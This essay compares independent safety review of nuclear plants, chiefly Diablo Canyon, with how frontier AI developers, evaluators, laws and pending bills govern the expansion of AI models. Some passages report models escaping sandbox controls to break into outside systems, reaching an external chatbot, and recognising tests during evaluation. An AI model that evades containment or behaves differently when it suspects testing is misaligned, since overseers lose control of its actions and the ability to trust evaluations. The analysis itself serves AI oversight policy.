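The order of reporting improved. Reedy sent its quality assurance audit to the NRC on 8 March, and PG&E sent its objections on 15 April (Crane, 1982, *Comments on the R. F. Reedy, Inc., Quality Assurance Audit Report*). PG&E could still correct mistakes, but the NRC now had both the original findings and the company's comments. People were still unsure what contact with the reviewers was proper, and in September 1982 the NRC sent Teledyne written guidelines.

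### From a sample to the whole design

The reviewers began by sampling the earthquake design. The early results were bad enough that PG&E decided in the summer of 1982 to re-evaluate all of the earthquake design with Bechtel, a large engineering company. The reviewers then stopped sampling the original design and instead examined the methods PG&E and Bechtel were using and checked samples of the new work.

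This returned most of the checking to PG&E. It was probably the only practical way to cover the whole earthquake design, and PG&E's work received more scrutiny than before. Palladino (1983), in *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns*, told Congress that NRC staff were also doing their own earthquake analyses as a benchmark. For the rest of the design, the reviewers continued to sample original work. If they found a problem that might occur elsewhere, PG&E had to look for it in all the safety-related systems it had designed. The reviewers had no direct role at Unit 2, where an internal PG&E group applied the lessons from Unit 1.

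A count of errors alone would be a poor measure of how dangerous the plant had been, because an error in a calculation did not always mean that the equipment was unsafe. The Independent Design Verification Program's *IDVP Completion Report* (1983) describes a shutter damper for which engineers had used the wrong earthquake values and left gravity out of the vertical acceleration. When the reviewers used the right values, the stresses were still within the limits, so they downgraded the error from class B to class C. A Cloud employee who had worked on the disputed drafts signed the error report, and the programme's management had to approve the change.

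### Getting the licence back

In December 1982 the NRC split the return of the licence into steps, so that PG&E could load fuel before finishing the work needed for higher power. Palladino gave Congress a schedule the following March, and PG&E missed every date in it.

| Permission | Forecast in March 1983 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading and pre-critical tests | March 1983 | 9 November 1983 |
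| Initial criticality and low-power tests | May 1983 | 13 April 1984 |
| Full power | June 1983 | Later in 1984 |

The dispute had also gone to an NRC appeal board, which held hearings on whether PG&E's verification was adequate. By the California attorney general's account, the board let the verification substitute for the faulty quality assurance programme. It asked whether PG&E could now show that the design was correct. According to the NRC, the board ruled in PG&E's favour in March 1984 but set a condition on how the company ran one of the plant's cooling water systems. The commissioners restored the low-power licence in April, and the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1984) completed the decision on full power.

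PG&E waited almost two years after the suspension to load fuel, and nearly 29 months to get the whole low-power licence back. The reviewers caused only part of that delay, because PG&E was also redoing its own analysis and modifying the plant.

California's utilities commission later had to decide how much of the plant's cost PG&E could recover from customers through electricity rates. PG&E claimed that the attorney general's approach would lead the commission to disallow $2.5 billion of that cost.

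### Peer review by the industry

Nuclear companies also review one another, in the United States mainly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and internationally through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The reviewers are largely people who run other plants, so they know what good operation looks like and are hard to fool.

A new plant typically has its WANO review after hot testing, one to two months before first fuel loading, according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). Some programmes may not be running yet, but the plans should be complete enough for the team to judge whether the plant will be ready for fuel loading, startup and full power. The team can therefore assess the staff and their preparations, but has no results from a running reactor to examine.

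Plants can also get help from WANO before the formal review. WANO says that if an earlier assistance visit finds a gap, the review is unlikely to list it as an area for improvement. This is good for safety, but it means one organization both coaches and assesses the plant. After a review at Leningrad II in Russia, a visiting Iranian official said the task had been to help staff prepare for startup, according to World Nuclear News' *Leningrad II-2 passes WANO pre-start peer review*.

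The public often hears about these reviews from the companies themselves. The Russian state corporation Rosatom announced the Leningrad result. In Belarus, where the team came from Russia and Ukraine, the announcement by Belarusian NPP (2021) included praise for the plant's openness and competent staff.

In the United States, the NRC can see some of INPO's findings. Under an agreement reproduced in Law Insider's *INPO Activities Sample Clauses*, NRC inspectors and managers can read construction evaluations at the plant, and managers can also read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC has also agreed to protect INPO's proprietary documents from disclosure as far as the law permits. Congress's audit agency, GAO (1991), found that the general agreements between the two were not legally binding and that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports.

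Critics of the Nine Mile Point plant in New York argued that INPO was doing the NRC's job and that the public should therefore see its reports. The case for confidentiality is that plant staff will admit more to fellow operators if their answers won't appear in a newspaper or a licensing hearing. But without the reports, an outsider can't tell whether a plant had serious problems or whether it fixed them.

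A bad peer review does not by itself stop an American plant. INPO and WANO can't suspend an NRC licence, and the startup conditions in Vogtle's licence did not require a review by either body. The plant's managers could decide to wait, and the NRC could order a stop if it learned of the problem the reviewers found. Another country could make a satisfactory review a condition of startup, which would give the reviewers much more power.

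### Who appoints, who pays, who reads and who decides

| Review | Who chose the reviewer | Who paid | Who saw the findings | Reviewer's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud's first review, 1981 | PG&E | PG&E | PG&E, then the NRC | Advised |
| Teledyne's programme, 1982 onward | PG&E proposed, NRC approved | PG&E | PG&E and the NRC, with public hearings | Advised |
| Peer review | INPO or WANO | Member companies | The plant, and sometimes the regulator | Advises |

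The second review at Diablo Canyon was better protected from PG&E's influence than the first, even though PG&E paid for both. The NRC could reject a proposed reviewer, and it had put a firm without Cloud's history in charge. But firms that review nuclear plants still want future work from nuclear companies. A regulator could protect a review further by hiring the reviewer itself and charging the company, much as the NRC bills companies for its staff's time. The regulator would then share the blame if the reviewer missed something.

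An independent review also achieves little if the company can keep the results to itself. According to a motion published by the NRC, opponents of Diablo Canyon accused PG&E of hiding an earlier independent audit that they said had revealed a major breakdown in quality assurance. NRC staff then had to work out whether PG&E had been required to report the audit. Requiring reviewers to send every draft to the regulator and the company at the same time would avoid that dispute, though it might make them write more guardedly.

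Teledyne could not restore the licence or keep it suspended. Its advice mattered because the NRC had already stopped the plant and would not let PG&E load fuel until the NRC was satisfied with the results.

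## Who approves the expansion of frontier AI models today

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, the company that built a frontier model decides when to expand its use. No official has to agree before the company gives the model to its own staff, connects it to new tools or releases it to the public. The company has growing duties to publish its safety rules, describe its tests and report serious incidents. Government institutes and outside evaluators examine some models and can advise the company, as Teledyne did at Diablo Canyon, but no regulator keeps the model on hold while the company considers their advice.

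### OpenAI

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. In research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for their ordinary work. In external deployment, OpenAI releases it to customers and the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

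The move from research to staff use is a little like loading fuel. The model is no longer isolated and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend, known as alignment, and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. One test replays records of past work in Codex, the company's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before a public release, staff run more tests, attack the safeguards with automated tools and publish the results. For the most capable models, they also bring in outside testers.

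OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes who decides when a model might cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage:

1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report. It covers whether the model may have reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or improving AI itself.
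2. If safeguards are needed, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and what risk remains.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
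5. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's advisory group resembles a reactor's test review board, but its position is weaker than that of some of those boards. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without it. Its records are better than the one-page form at Susquehanna, because OpenAI has to document the group's reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of the results and recommendations.

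It's harder to tell who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Financial Times had described OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks as disbanded in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the Musk v. Altman trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's governance. Kolter described only requests, although the group says the committee can halt a release. The startup procedures from the four American reactors record no refusal comparable to these requests.

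OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a step. Its 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), even if only staff use them. It also covers major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. In unclear cases, the advisory group decides whether the framework applies.

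OpenAI also sets the standard a model has to meet. Its framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI needs no outside approval to change its framework, whereas PPL needed the NRC's approval to loosen its main vibration limits at Susquehanna.

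OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026, when Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, was likely to reach that level, the company said it had paused some training of its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company also considered its original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release. The pauses suggest that the internal rules had some force, but OpenAI itself judged how dangerous the model was, defined the safeguards it needed and decided when they were sufficient.

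OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described giving some staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end.

An approval process controls only the steps people choose to take, and in two cases models gained access that nobody had approved. The same month, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September another model in training reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about another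 two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the second incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Safety would then be checked during training, not only once the model is finished. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it's hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

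### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decision. Under the 2025 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, they considered reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. This worked like a notification condition inside the company, because the directors learned of the step in advance but did not have to reply. Since a revision in 2026, Anthropic has relied more on periodic risk reports.

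In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a further control in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI models more capable). Using a model this way is an expansion that customers never see, but it could matter more than a public release if the model speeds up the development of its successor.

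A fixed wait is useful only if somebody uses it to look for faults and has the authority to extend it. At Susquehanna, PPL's 96-hour wait could not start until the NRC confirmed receiving the evidence. Anthropic set its own wait and can shorten or drop it.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Both decisions could let a rival overtake Anthropic, since by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A utility that holds its reactor at half power doesn't normally face that risk, so a developer's managers may feel more pressure to go ahead.

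Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Earlier that year, the framework assigned approval of the company's response to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on risks from very advanced AI.

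| Developer | Steps that call for a review | Main evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff use, public release and major changes to a model | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, alignment tests | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board |
| Anthropic | Training or release of models that may need stronger safeguards | Capability and safeguard reports, periodic risk reports | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general authority |
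| Google DeepMind | External launch and some large-scale internal use, once a model reaches a threshold | Safety case | Safety staff | Internal councils | Google's management |

Other developers make similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists commitments to test models at set times, create internal and external oversight, and halt development if models gain dangerous abilities before protections are in place. Outsiders can use these commitments to criticize a company for breaking its own rules. But the commitments have much less force than a condition in a reactor licence, except where a law requires a company to follow its published policy.

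### What government institutes do before release

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some frontier models before public release, but they depend on the developers' cooperation. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute has similar voluntary arrangements.

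The two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards resisted attempts to get around them. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) cautions that the institutes had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have broadened the findings.

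No law in either country guarantees the institutes a minimum number of days to examine a model, so their time depends on the developer's schedule and when the model is ready. NRC inspectors must also work around the company's schedule, but they receive test procedures about 60 days in advance and have a legal right to enter the plant. An institute's staff can examine only what the developer has agreed to show them.

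The UK AI Security Institute has continued to get access to models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes its testing of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, although the model often considered that it might be in a test. The institute can tell the developer about a weakness in time to fix it, and its specialists may know more about weapons or cyberattacks than the developer's staff do.

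Neither institute can block a release, even if it finds a serious fault. If the developer disagrees with the finding, the institute can publish its concerns or alert other parts of government. A resident inspector at Vogtle can't personally stop the reactor either, but the inspector's agency can order the company to shut it down.

### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models require developers to publish or report information, but they differ in how much of it developers must provide before the model is in use.

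| Law | Status | Before or at expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, and a report by the time of each new model's release | Incident reports within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
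| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Published safety framework | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Notice that a model is above the training threshold, and a detailed report by release for companies that follow the EU's code | Serious incident reports and updates |

SB 53 comes closest to a notification condition. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Such a report is far more informative than Southern Nuclear's one-sentence notices. But the law does not require California to review the report before the release, and a developer can release the model as soon as it publishes the report,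 which leaves the state no time to object.

Developers give less advance notice of internal use. Every three months, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer could therefore give a model to thousands of employees, or set it to work on AI research, well before sending the next summary.

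New York follows much of California's approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported that the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so officials learn of them sooner, but still only after they have happened.

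Illinois's SB 315 requires independent auditors to check the developer's account each year. It is the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Annual audits can show whether a company follows its procedures, but a company might release several models between audits, and the findings on one model could come after its replacement.

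The EU gets the earliest notice, because a developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. The law presumes that such models pose systemic risk, and their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice must also give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model by the time of release. The code allows up to 15 more working days if the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim report.

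A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company for refusing. This is closer to the NRC's power to issue orders than to France's hold points at Flamanville. The Commission has to find a reason to intervene, and by then many customers may depend on the model.

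OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer applies the European and Californian rules. It covers risks of incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. The company must document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. This is good practice because a model's risks can change when users find new uses for it. But OpenAI decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the framework says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts.

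The framework also allows expansion between reports. For models under the EU law, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that further training or new connections to its systems have materially undermined the case for safety. Otherwise, it considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It does not have to update a report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

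### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn with good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly the NRC's minimum of two resident inspectors at a plant, though only for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

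If each AI model helps a company build the next one faster, people have less time to find faults between expansions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

Anthropic stated publicly in its August risk report that AI had considerably sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly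 two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

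Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it presented a close and uncertain result as a clear one. METR could not measure the speed-up precisely either. Its estimate from one benchmark index was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Because the evidence is so ambiguous, the judgement of whether the company has crossed the line depends heavily on who makes it. Anthropic made it first, and the public learned that METR disagreed almost four months after the date the models were assessed for.

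Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic chose what to remove from an assessment of itself.

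The agreement protected METR in some ways by letting it reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic allowed much more openness than PG&E did in its contract with Cloud at Diablo Canyon, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

OpenAI began a similar programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The NRC and PG&E had to work out some of these matters after the argument over Cloud's drafts. But METR now assesses both companies and needs their permission to return. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to make a harsh finding if it could lose the access it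 needs for its next review.

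## Proposals to move the decision outside the AI company

Since 2023, researchers, politicians and AI companies have proposed giving people outside a developer some power over when its frontier models expand. Under some proposals, a company would need government permission to release a model. Others would let the company go ahead unless the government objected, or would require it to hire outside auditors. The main bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would combine auditors with a power to stop dangerous models, but a developer could still release a model without prior approval.

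### Government approval

Licensing had prominent supporters early on. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed approval scheme for frontier AI, quotes Senate testimony from two of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. Jason Matheny, who headed the research organization RAND, wanted guarantees of security before companies deployed their models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework that would have made a licence depend on risk management, testing, control of training data and incident reporting, and let regulators audit applicants.

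*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would require a developer to show that a new model met specified safety standards before releasing it widely, and to keep meeting them afterwards. A development licence would apply earlier, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release. In both cases the developer would have to wait for the regulator's approval, as EDF did at Flamanville's hold points. A legislature would still have to set a deadline for the regulator and give the developer a way to appeal.

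The paper did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, because the burden could have been out of proportion to the danger. Licensing might become warranted once models could pose severe risks to public safety. That reason for waiting is much weaker now that OpenAI has placed one of its models in its Critical category.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined a different precedent, the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. The agency requires a drug company to run experiments, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell argued that frontier AI fits this approach badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can list all the possible harms or estimate their odds, harm can spread from one system to others, and many companies may help build and use a single model. A customer can retrain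 an approved model or connect it to new tools, whereas an approved pill has the same ingredients in every pharmacy. They thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more practical.

These proposals take little from nuclear regulation. Anderljung and colleagues refer to high-risk industries in general. The best-known nuclear comparison is in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. They wanted an international body that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and publishes safety recommendations, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may start. The proposal therefore borrows international inspection from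 the IAEA and adds a power over deployment that the IAEA does not have over reactors. OpenAI's 2026 paper on safety cases instead cites nuclear power as a standard of rigour that AI developers will find hard to reach.

By 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal had moved from proposing licences to proposing compulsory testing. Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not release such a system outside the company without joining the programme and giving the department the information it requested, which could include the code, training data and model weights. The fine for breaking this rule would be at least $1 million a day.

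The department would offer tests and give the developer a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release its model even if the report found serious risks. The bill also sets no deadline for testing a particular model and gives the developer no special route of appeal. If the department said nothing, a developer that had joined the programme and answered every request could probably go ahead, but the bill does not define participation. An official could argue that a developer is not participating until the tests are over, and a slow test could then delay a release indefinitely.

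The blog Chemical Facility Security News concluded that the bill gave the department no formal power to regulate AI, but that the demands for information and the fines would amount to regulation in practice. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. A department that has to test every large model with its existing staff may work slowly or superficially, and developers would have reason to object to either. The NRC avoids some of this problem by billing companies for its staff's time.

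Handing over a model's weights also creates a risk of theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas a reactor's test results are not enough to build a reactor. The Department of Energy's long experience of guarding nuclear secrets is a reason to choose it. It would be safer still for officials to examine the weights on the developer's computers, which the bill neither requires nor forbids.

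The bill's ban on release does not cover use by the developer's own staff. A company would have to join the programme when it took steps to start training, but it could use the finished model for AI research without giving outsiders access.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An outright ban means Congress decides in advance. A developer cannot use good test results to win approval for a banned system, and the ban stays in place if officials do not act. The definitions therefore matter more than they would in a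 licensing law, which would let a regulator approve a harmless model even if it met an overly broad definition.

Some opponents think any requirement for prior approval would violate the right to free speech. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called a model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." Prior restraint means the government blocks something before it is published. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, thought Duffield was raising a false alarm, and that Congress needs critics who can tell an unconstitutional bill from one they merely dislike. The objection is strongest against rules about what a model may say, and weaker against a rule that developers must test whether their model can break into a power company's computers.

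### Government objection

The government has already stopped frontier models without a law designed for the purpose. In mid-2026, amid concern about cyberattacks, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company cut off all users to avoid accidentally breaking the order. The Cato Institute objected that the administration had given no public explanation. LawAI, a legal research group, called the result a de facto licensing regime and argued that Congress urgently needed to write a proper framework.

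Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after releasing a longer draft in June. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could stop the model's training, release or internal use, or issue a narrower order, such as one cutting off a group of users or requiring a particular safeguard.

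The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. To keep the model stopped for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings.

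Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on day 0 and asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day it can. The Secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, so the decision could come on day 40. The provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while it is in force, which leaves five days. If the Secretary doesn't issue a final order in that time, the provisional order ends, and a new one needs materially different facts.

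Under the FRONTIER Act, inaction by the Secretary of Commerce has an unusual effect. A model may run unless the Secretary stops it, and a stopped model may run again if the Secretary then fails to act in time. The deadline protects companies from officials who stop a model and then forget about it, but a department overwhelmed by a real emergency could miss the deadline and let its order lapse.

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) reported in October that Politico had obtained a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. The draft used the FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but covered only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as theft,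 extortion and violence by models acting without meaningful human oversight.

The larger difference is that, under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce could not issue an order itself. It would have to ask a federal court for one and make its own detailed case about the danger, separate from anything an outside evaluator had found (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

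| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a stop | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from several kinds of weapon, serious crimes by a model or loss of control | The same figures, but only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination at first, then written findings | Detailed case presented to a court |
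| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court |
| Deadline | Provisional order ends within 45 days, final order after 90 unless renewed | Evaluators must report an imminent danger within 72 hours |
| If the government does nothing | The model stays in use, and any existing order lapses | The model stays in use |
| Appeal | Hearing at the department, then a federal court once there is a final order | The court hears the case before it blocks anything |

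If an outside evaluator concluded on a Monday that a deployed model could help an ordinary criminal shut down a hospital network, the Department of Commerce should know by Thursday under either bill. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the model that day and argue with the company afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to write a petition and persuade a judge while customers kept using the model. Judges can act quickly in emergencies, but a judge who has to decide a technical dispute without deferring to either side's experts may reasonably want time to understand it.

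Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also criticised the draft for telling the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. This instruction would favour letting the model run, although the court would not have ignored that harm altogether, because it would already have had to find an imminent danger. Calvin also thought the draft would make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a model, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

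The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security, and with provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise its draft AI safety bill after safety advocates attacked it. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the text translated ideas Anthropic had already published and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so leaving out stronger measures weakens their chances in later negotiations.

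There is a serious case for having a court decide first. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, who must consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional claims. A company that had fallen out with the administration could therefore lose up to 45 days, when its closest rivals may be only a few months behind. Anthropic had good reason to worry about this after the export controls on its models. The Department of Commerce also promotes American business, so a future Secretary might be too lenient with a favoured company. Critics of the Department of Energy's reactor programme raise a similar objection.

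The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court any other restriction based on that risk. But this limit does not cover restrictions that officials justify by a lesser danger, so an administration could avoid the bill's deadlines and hearings by describing the threat as less serious than it believed.

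Congress had not acted on the FRONTIER Act by the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI measures had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act also requires two kinds of outside check. A large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model after one easy test, the company could pass the audit by running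 that test, but the verifier should find the framework inadequate.

The developer would choose and hire its verifier, but only from organizations licensed by the Department of Commerce. To get a licence, an organization would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Its assessments would then follow a fixed timetable:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the department at the same time. It lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
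2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department a summary with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

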